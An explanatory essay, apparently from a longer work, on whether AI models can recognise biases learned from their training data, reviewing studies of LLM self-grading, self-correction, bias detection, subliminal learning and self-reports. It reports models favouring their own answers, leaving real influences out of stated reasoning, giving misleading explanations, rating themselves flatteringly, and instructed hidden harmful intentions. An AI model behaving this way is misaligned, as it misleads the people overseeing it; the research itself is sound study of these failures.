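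Neither side disputes that the hiring model is limited because the convergence theorems cover only questions that the observations would eventually settle. Belot's example is a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one and is either a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will eventually show which side it favours but never which coin it is, and a Bayesian can admit this.

Suppose a Bayesian starts out 90% sure that the hiring records are accurate and so 30% of the second group are suitable. It gives the other 10% to the hypothesis that half are suitable and the assessors reject two in every five suitable people. Both hypotheses predict an approval rate of 30%, so even a million records would leave their probabilities unchanged. The estimated share of suitable people stays at 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%. Lin and colleagues' theorem describes this obstacle for spurious features.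 The Bayesian can be confident about what the assessors will write next and still doubt that they are right, but it must start with that doubt, and these records can't strengthen it.

### Circular support and Neurath's ship

Philosophers call the general difficulty epistemic circularity, a term associated with William Alston's 1986 article of that name. Suppose someone argues that eyesight is reliable by listing times it was correct, such as when there seemed to be a cup on the table and there was one. If each entry could be confirmed only by looking again, the list already relies on eyesight. Alston held that such an argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its premises don't include the claim that eyesight is reliable. If eyesight is reliable, the premises may even be justified. But a fortune-teller could compile an equally good list by consulting the same crystal ball twice,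 so a perfect score doesn't distinguish a reliable source from an unreliable one. The held-out test of the hiring model has the same weakness when its developers take it as evidence about who can do the job.

People can't set aside all their beliefs to check them either. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. By this analogy, a learner can use standards from its training to look for a fault in that training, but it needs some that don't share the fault.

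### What a search for contradictions can find

In self-critique, a model judges its own output, and it can do so by standards it learned from the same source as its biases. Suppose the hiring model also reads text, and has learned from the company's handbook that an applicant's group is irrelevant to suitability. It can assess the same application twice, changing only the group. If its answers are 50% and 30%, they contradict that principle, and the model can discover this without outside information.

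The model could resolve the contradiction by raising the second figure to 50%, lowering the first to 30% or abandoning the principle. Only raising the second figure would be correct here, and choosing that requires a reason to trust the principle and the first group's records more than the second group's.

Parts of the data can also contradict each other. The 30% might be an average of two offices, one of which approved 50% of the second group and the other 10%. If the applicants to both offices were alike, at least one office misjudged them. The model still has to work out which, and siding with the majority of offices would make its judgments worse if most offices were too harsh.

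These checks can help a good deal when a prejudice is inconsistent, or when the people who hold it also profess principles that condemn it. They can't detect a consistent bias, because nothing in the data contradicts it. Suppose the same assessors marked the aptitude tests and wrote the references, marking the second group down in both, and the handbook says to judge applicants by tests and references alone. The principle, the tests, the references and the verdicts then all support 30%. Changing the group on an application doesn't change the answer, because the model responds to the marks. Krestnikov's small language models were in a similar position when all the wrong solutions came from a single false rule.

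### Language models as judges of their own work

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. When a model grades its own answers, its standards come from the same training as the answers. A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own, so how often it does so doesn't by itself show favouritism. Two studies from 2025 used outside judgements to separate favouritism from quality.

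Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ × (1 for the judge's own answer, 0 for another's)

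Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ is the bonus it adds when scoring its own answers. In the researchers' example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. The full version also allows for differences between the six qualities and for favouritism towards models from the same company.

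GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers and those of other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. All three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. With ratings this noisy, the correction for quality misses some real differences, so a judge that writes better answers may appear to favour itself. The method also counts any taste that people and models share, perhaps for fluent prose, as quality.

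*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other language models. The judge chose between its own answer and a rival's, in both orders, on 500 prompts from a collection of general instructions. The researchers took the share of comparisons that the judge awarded to itself and subtracted the share that the panel awarded to it. In the results below, the rival is always the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The last two judges are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

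| Judge | Wins it gave itself | Wins the panel gave it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers, but less often than the panel did, so the preference was no sign of favouritism. Small models did much worse. Against the same rival, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights favoured its own answers by 41.7 points more than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues also checked their panel against human judgements on 100 prompts. The two agreed on 74% of the prompts, and their overall win rates differed by 3 points. Differences of two or three points in the table are therefore weak evidence, but a difference of 41.7 points is hard to dismiss.

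Style accounts for part of the preference. When the researchers had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same "attractive" style, the difference for the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This fits the worry about learned standards, since a model that has learned to favour one style will both write in that style and rate it highly.

A model can also favour its own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. On its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and Gemini's with the unpleasant ones 98.4% of the time. Through the interface for programmers, with no instruction identifying the model, it did so 52.7% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure rose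 to 94.3% when one added line identified it as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. Instructions to be neutral did not remove the effect.

A consistency check could catch this second kind of bias, because the same model gives opposite answers when the names change. A model's preference for its own style is harder to catch this way, since the model can apply it to every answer without contradiction. Both 2025 studies of grading needed judgements from outside the model to measure this preference.

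### Correcting its own reasoning

Language models in 2023 were bad at finding their own mistakes in reasoning, which ought to be easier to find than a consistent bias because a faulty step often contradicts another step. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. In some earlier reports of successful self-correction, researchers had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

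That result no longer describes the leading models on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had begun to re-examine its own steps during training that rewarded correct final answers, without worked examples of how to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in a model's own unfinished answer. On average, fourteen models without this kind of training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models could correct themselves but seldom did. As of 2026, leading models routinely test and revise their own work during long programming and mathematical tasks.

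They still learn this skill from outside feedback, which now comes during training instead of after each answer. A program that checks sums doesn't share the model's mistakes, so a model rewarded by it learns to check its work in ways that tend to produce correct sums. If the developers of the hiring model trained it in the same way, the "correct answers" would be the assessors' verdicts. The model would get better at detecting when its estimate for the second group differed from 30%, and would change it back.

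## Can a model find the bias when it is shown the data?

A language model normally can't look up its training data when it answers a question, and has only what training left in its weights. But developers can give it some of the data to read and ask whether the data is biased. Finding a bias is easiest when the model reads a single passage and is told which bias to look for. It is harder when the bias shows only across thousands of examples, and harder still when a careful reader of those examples would notice nothing unusual.

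### A named bias in one passage

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave language models a sentence followed by a question, such as whether the text contained a threat. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p(threat) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" a probability of 0.01, its estimate is 75%. The researchers called this self-diagnosis because GPT-2 had written the sentences and versions of GPT-2 were among the models that judged them. The smallest model did no better than chance on any of six faults. The largest GPT-2 averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest version of another model, T5, averaged 87.3%.

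The right answers came from Perspective API, an automated service that scores comments for rudeness, threats and similar faults. The test was easier than it sounds because, for each fault, the researchers used only the 10,000 sentences the service scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. The service is also an imperfect standard, since its toxicity scores correlated at only 0.65 with people's ratings on a small sample.

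Comments written by people were much harder. In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked a model with 1.3 billion weights whether each of 1,209 Reddit comments contained bias. Human annotators had judged about half of them biased, and the model was right 42.1% of the time. Worked examples raised its accuracy to 53.0% at best. When the researchers asked which kind of bias a comment contained, the model correctly named political bias in 59% to 75% of cases, depending on the style of the question, but never named bias about age, nationality or disability. A model that answered "political affiliation" by default would score about the same.

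Newer models miss far fewer biased passages, but they also flag many unbiased ones. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, combined twelve English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased against some group. They gave chat models a written definition of the biases to look for and, in some tests, examples similar to the text being checked. They also fine-tuned much smaller models, with at most 1.5 billion weights, on part of the collection.

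| Model | Method | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt without examples | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt with ten examples | 4.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Prompt with ten examples | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | Prompt with ten examples | 2.3% | 77.5% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuning | 7.5% | 20.3% |

False alarms matter more in a real corpus, where most passages are unbiased. If 100 passages in every 10,000 were biased, Llama would flag about 95 of them at the error rates in the second row, along with about 5,500 of the 9,900 unbiased passages. Real passages may be easier to classify, because many of the unbiased texts in the collection mention a group without attacking it. In one, the writer complains that people assume every Black person is a criminal. The chat models date from 2024, and stronger ones may also do better.

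The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they had trained on other texts from the same datasets, labelled by the datasets' creators, and so had learned the creators' standard of what counts as biased. The difference in scores was greatest for sentences that link jobs to gender. On the two parts of WinoBias, a dataset of such sentences, Llama 3.1 70B had F1 scores of 42 and 50, while fine-tuned DeBERTa had 92 and 99. F1 is a measure out of 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of the biased texts and most of its flags are right.

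Llama's low scores there are partly understandable, because a single sentence that calls a nurse "she" isn't obviously biased. The bias is in how often nurses are women across the whole dataset, which a model can't detect by reading one passage at a time.

### Correcting a bias on request

A model can sometimes reduce a bias without finding it first. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested chat models from the AI company Anthropic on questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell.

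The researchers scored the models' bias from 0, for no bias, to 1, for answers that always follow the stereotype. Without further instructions, the larger models scored about 0.20. Asking the largest model, which has 175 billion weights, to avoid stereotypes cut its score by about 43%. When it also had to write out how it would avoid them before answering, its score fell by about 84%.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that this ability appears at 22 billion weights. The stereotype questions are weak evidence for that threshold, because smaller models showed almost no bias on them and so had little to correct. A second test, on pronouns, is better evidence. At every size, the models' use of "her" for different occupations correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in those jobs, but asking them to avoid gender bias lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion weights.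 *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes the interpretation, arguing from models' behaviour and internal states that they are not morally sensitive and use outside feedback poorly.

In the pronoun test, Ganguli and colleagues set the standard the model was asked to meet. The largest model's correlation was close to 0 when they asked it to avoid stereotypes and to reason first, and close to 1 when they gave it the real percentages to match. They took no position on which result was better.

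In a third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit students to a class. By default, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When it was asked to ignore race and reason about fairness, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. If the model had been measuring its own bias and removing it, the difference should have ended near zero. Instead, it seems to have shifted its answers in the direction the request suggested.

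### Telling collections apart

In 2011, the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a program to identify which of twelve collections an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the program should have done no better than chance, but it did much better.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three much larger collections: photographs from Flickr, captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp, a set of images from a general crawl of the web. After training on a million images from each, a neural network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000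 weights reached 72.4%.

Liu and He also split one collection into three parts at random. A network could memorise which part each training image belonged to, but on new images it did no better than guessing. Its success in telling separate collections apart therefore came from real differences between them.

Many of those differences have little to do with what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the collections contain images of different sizes. Resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces that a network can learn to detect. They trained three networks on the game and then gave them 1,000 artificial textures, 100 pixels wide, that depicted nothing. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of these to DataComp, where images of that size are common.

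Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the real images into three groups by content, without using the collections' names. The groups matched the collections for only 47.0% of images. This probably understates how much the collections differ in content, because sorting finds only the most prominent groupings. A simple classifier trained on the same measurements of content, with the collections' names, reached 66.9%, though it may have picked up some remaining traces of image size.

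A network can do well at the game by detecting a regularity without judging whether it is a bias. It outputs only the name of a collection, which doesn't indicate whether the clue was the picture's subject or its size, which collection is less representative, or whether the difference matters for any purpose. The network would also miss a slant that all three collections shared. Liu and He distinguish this kind of bias from social prejudice. Their example is a collection of pictures of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of prejudice but represents the world very badly.

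### What a set of ratings rewards

A description in words is more useful than a collection's name because people can compare the description with a standard. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) produce such descriptions for the human ratings used in post-training. They look for the qualities that raters reward, and they don't decide in advance what those might be.

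*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes the approach. A program first turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A network called a sparse autoencoder then re-expresses that list as a combination of a few features, chosen from many, that people can name. One feature, for example, is having several paragraphs and headings. A final step selects the features that best predict which answers the raters preferred. In six widely used datasets, five to ten features accounted for much of the pattern in the ratings.

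One dataset Movva and colleagues examined comes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They found that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance.

This is closer to recognising a bias than the image game, because the method found a pattern nobody had named and expressed it in a form people could judge. Judging the pattern was still a separate step. Someone who thinks chat models refuse too many harmless requests might see some of those votes as a useful correction, but Movva and colleagues applied a standard of safety that did not come from the votes.

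*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also divides the work between AI models and people. It turns ratings into written principles and uses models to evaluate the principles, which people can then inspect for signs of the raters' biases.

Ratings can reveal a preference only if the answers give raters a chance to express it. If every answer in a dataset is in standard English, for example, the ratings contain no evidence about whether the raters would give lower ratings to answers in a dialect. *What's In My Human Feedback?* therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters show.

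### A pattern no reader notices

Some patterns in data seem invisible to readers. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those sequences also developed a preference for owls, although the numbers have no obvious connection with birds.

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) looked for the trace in a base model's probabilities. Amram told the chat version of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, that it loved owls, or that it loved trains, and had it continue 1,000 number sequences under each instruction. Amram then tested whether the base version's probabilities could show which instruction had been used for a sequence.

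The base model scores each sequence twice. The first time, it receives an introduction describing an assistant that loves owls, then the request and the sequence. It gives every token in the sequence a probability, and the product of these is the sequence's likelihood under the owl introduction. The second time, the introduction describes an assistant that loves trains. The likelihood ratio is the owl likelihood divided by the train likelihood. In an invented example with three tokens, the probabilities might be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 after the owl introduction, which multiply to 0.001. After the train introduction they might be 0.10, 0.16 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.0008. The ratio is 1.25, which is slight evidence for owls over trains.

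Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and the evidence from several sequences x_i can then be added up:

Λ = Σ_i [ log P(x_i | owls) − log P(x_i | trains) ]

A higher total points more strongly to owls. In the example, one sequence contributes log 1.25, or about 0.22.

Amram measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen owl sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen train sequence. Suppose three owl sequences score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and three train sequences score 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. The owl sequence has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

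The AUC was only 0.62 for single sequences, but it rose to 0.96 when Amram added up the scores of thirty sequences from the same source. About this much improvement is expected if each sequence carries a little independent evidence. Adding thirty scores multiplies the average difference between the two sources by thirty, but multiplies the random variation only by the square root of thirty, about 5.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, this raises the AUC from 0.62 to about 0.95.

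Amram also asked chat models the question directly. The models saw the two possible instructions and one response at a time, and had to choose which assistant had written the response. The table gives the AUC over thirty responses for each method. The last row uses ordinary written advice from a model that Amram told to secretly wish the user harm while acting helpfully. Amram removed any answers that revealed the instruction.

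| Comparison | Base model's likelihoods | Generating model, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no instruction, numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm or no instruction, written advice | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The likelihoods were not always clearly better than asking the model directly, which worked almost as well for owls and eagles. They also failed to distinguish number sequences written by a model with a secret wish to harm the user from those written by one with a secret wish to befriend the user, with an AUC of 0.52.

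A model that couldn't tell the sequences apart would score about 0.5. The generating model's score of 0.02 means that it separated them almost perfectly but connected the difference with the wrong instruction. Anyone with a few labelled examples could have reversed its answers and scored 0.98. Amram left the score as it was because a real investigator would have no such examples.

The base model's success doesn't amount to recognising a bias either, because it only assigned probabilities, while Amram chose the introductions and compared the results. The choice of introduction matters a good deal. An introduction that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention also picked out the written answers of the owl-loving model, although that model had been told to express its love rather than hide it. Given six possible instructions and thirty written answers, the method identified the right instruction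 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The method is therefore best at testing a suspicion that someone already has.

A trace in training data also does not always affect the model. Models that Amram fine-tuned on the owl sequences named owls as their favourite animal at most 2% of the time.

### Predicting a habit before training

For a developer, the more practical question is what a dataset will do to a model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this without training the model. They built datasets meant to make a model favour pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City, and used people and language models to screen out any visible link to the subject. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the screened datasets.

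Their method uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads. They ran the untrained model, meaning the one not yet fine-tuned on the new data, over the dataset and recorded each layer's hidden state at the end of every example. They averaged these into one list h per layer. Then they asked the model questions such as what its favourite animal was, and added the average to its hidden states a while it answered:

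ã = a + α · h

The number α controls how strongly the data influence the answer. The share of answers that name pandas is the prediction of how the model would answer after training. On one processor, making this prediction for the model Qwen3 14B took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training.

| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
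| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result for each case, which they could only pick out by knowing the outcome. Someone making a real prediction wouldn't know it. In one test with Reagan, the prediction was 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3.

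Despite its failure with New York, the method may have measured the data's slant correctly. Training on comparable data without the slant reduced the model's preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. The slanted data therefore seem to have favoured the city slightly, as the method indicated, while fine-tuning itself lowered the preference by much more. An average of the data's hidden states can't be expected to capture the effect of fine-tuning itself.

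As in Amram's experiments, someone had to know what to ask about. A developer who didn't think to ask the model about its favourite animal would have missed the panda bias. The datasets also consisted entirely of slanted examples. Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when such examples are mixed with ordinary ones, as they would be in most real training data.

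## Can a model report the biases it has absorbed?

People can ask a model about itself instead of giving it data to examine. The easiest report to obtain is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If an applicant's religion affected a decision, the reasoning should include that, but models often leave such influences out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning.

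### Causes missing from the stated reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for "unverbalized biases", which change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and leave open whether the shift is unfair.

The search starts with a collection of applications, such as loan applications. A program sorts them into ten groups of similar applications. A language model reads three from each group and, without seeing any decisions, proposes attributes that might influence one. For each attribute, the model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. Following these instructions produces two versions of each application that should differ only in that attribute. Another model checks for unintended differences,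 and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.

The model under test then decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. The researchers look at the pairs where its decision changes between versions. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 loan applications and approves 60 only in the version that mentions a minority religion and 25 only in the version that mentions a majority one. The approval rates differ by 3.5 percentage points. If religion had no influence, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers require stronger evidence when they test more attributes, because otherwise some would seem influential by chance.

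Finally, a language model searches the reasoning in the flipped pairs for any use of the attribute as a reason. If it finds this in more than 30% of the pairs, the attribute doesn't count as unverbalized. The search begins with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at each stage, dropping attributes that have little chance of reaching statistical significance.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models decided whom to interview for a software job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. The table shows the number of models in which the search found each unmentioned influence.

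| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic minorities | Other unmentioned influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Speaking Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Good English (3), formal writing (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair where the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

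When the researchers planted a bias by instructing a model to favour some attribute secretly, the search found it 85% of the time. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the search always excluded it. But the search can only find influences that a language model proposes, and some pairs of applications may still differ in unintended ways.

A model with few unverbalized biases isn't necessarily unbiased or candid. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest, partly because it often discussed applicants' backgrounds. It mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok tended to note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. The search counts that as a mention, even though the statement is false if the background influenced the decision.

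The direction of a bias can also depend on the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, some of them old, to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and in both roles every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in stereotyped wording, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of the four tested as senior experts.

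None of these models was among those that favoured women for interviews, so the two results don't show that any one model does both. But they do show why a general question such as "Are you biased against women?" may have no single correct answer, so an accurate report would have to specify which decision it covers.

### How much an explanation reveals

A model that doesn't mention religion while deciding on a loan might still be able to report, if asked, that religion influenced the decision. Even incomplete explanations can be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations from 18 models helped other models predict the decisions of those 18.

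In one of their tasks, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, who differed in at most two details. It did this with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%. Across seven kinds of decision, the gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

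Any plausible explanation might help, so the researchers also used explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The advantage is small, but it suggests that a model's explanation of its own decision contains some information that another model's explanation doesn't.

For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men.

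That explanation concealed a preference for saving women, but such cases weren't typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex or race did not. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures came from difficulty describing complicated criteria, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

### Differences that don't reach the answer

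A model can also have a bias in its internal calculations that its decisions don't show. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small chat models, with 2, 8 and 9 billion weights. They recorded the models' hidden states for sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences typical of a beginner. Subtracting the average for beginners from the average for experts gave a list of numbers, e, that points in the direction of expertise. For a new prompt with hidden state h, the expertise score is

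E = h · e / ‖e‖

which measures how far h lies in that direction.

The prompts were questions from 20 professions, each followed by a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Fuentes and Mueller compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers, assuming that a model will write more complex text for an expert. The scores varied more between groups of users than the reading levels did. Aside from factors that could reasonably matter, such as age and education, only users' income clearly affected reading level.

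To test whether the scores could affect decisions, the researchers changed the hidden states directly. Moving them towards "beginner" lowered the largest model's acceptance rate for job applicants from 78.4% to 52.7%. But when the researchers changed only the names on 111 résumés to suggest a different sex or race, they found no significant differences in the models' hiring rates.

The evidence for hidden differences by race and sex is less clear than this contrast suggests. The paper describes differences in expertise scores between racial groups, but a caption to the main results states that differences by gender and race were not significant, without specifying the measure. Llama 3 8B often gave higher expertise scores to the applicants it rejected, so its decisions must have depended largely on something else.

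In the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that post-training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association intact. They compare this to people who sincerely reject a prejudice but show it in indirect tests. Fuentes and Mueller's results are compatible with that account but can't confirm it, because all three models had already been through post-training. Whatever the cause, a model whose answers are less biased than its associations could correctly report that it hires men and women equally often and still miss the biased associations.

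### Is the report about the model that gives it?

A model might describe its own behaviour correctly only because it knows how AI models usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a study to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to users who object, ability on exam questions, gaming a scoring system, dangerous misuse of tools, lying under pressure, breaking rules (two evaluations) and harmful behaviour by AI agents. They tested six small or medium-sized models, and also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without written reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

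Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the test of giving in, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and the researchers calculate the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates. An r of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give in.

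A model may correctly predict that it gives in more often on philosophy than on arithmetic. If almost all models behave this way, the prediction could come from general knowledge of models rather than knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also compared each model's behaviour with other models' predictions about themselves and with those models' measured behaviour.

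| Source of the prediction | r, all nine evaluations | r, demographic bias |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.29 |
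| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The controls suggest that the 0.24 does not reflect self-knowledge. Asking a model about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking it about itself, since the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 is within the margin of error. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). A model given a record of its own results under other conditions had no advantage over a separate model given the same record. The first reached 0.19 and the second 0.28.

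A model can report something specific about itself only where models behave differently. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam ability was specific to each model, which left little to report. Demographic bias was one of the areas where models differed most, but they mostly failed to report their own particular biases.

One possible exception came when a model saw the exact questions on demographic bias. Its predictions about itself then added a little information beyond what could be predicted from other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar caution that the model could have done this by reading the questions carefully, without any self-knowledge.

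On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a small improvement is still possible. Written reasoning improved some of the models' predictions about themselves, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much.

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On exam ability, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates higher. Demographic bias did not show the effect, perhaps because that evaluation measures a difference between groups and neither direction is flattering.

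*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar pattern in 24 models, which rated their own altruism at 77.5% of the maximum on average but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. A rating and a share of choices aren't strictly comparable, so the difference is weak evidence that the models overrate themselves. The more altruistic models tended to rate themselves higher, but the correlation of 0.36 was not statistically significant.

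Blandfort and Pawar's results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, who asked for an explanation of a single decision. The information behind one decision is present in the model's hidden states while it makes that decision. But a bias is a rate across many decisions, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model represents that rate. They also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of their rates, but the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

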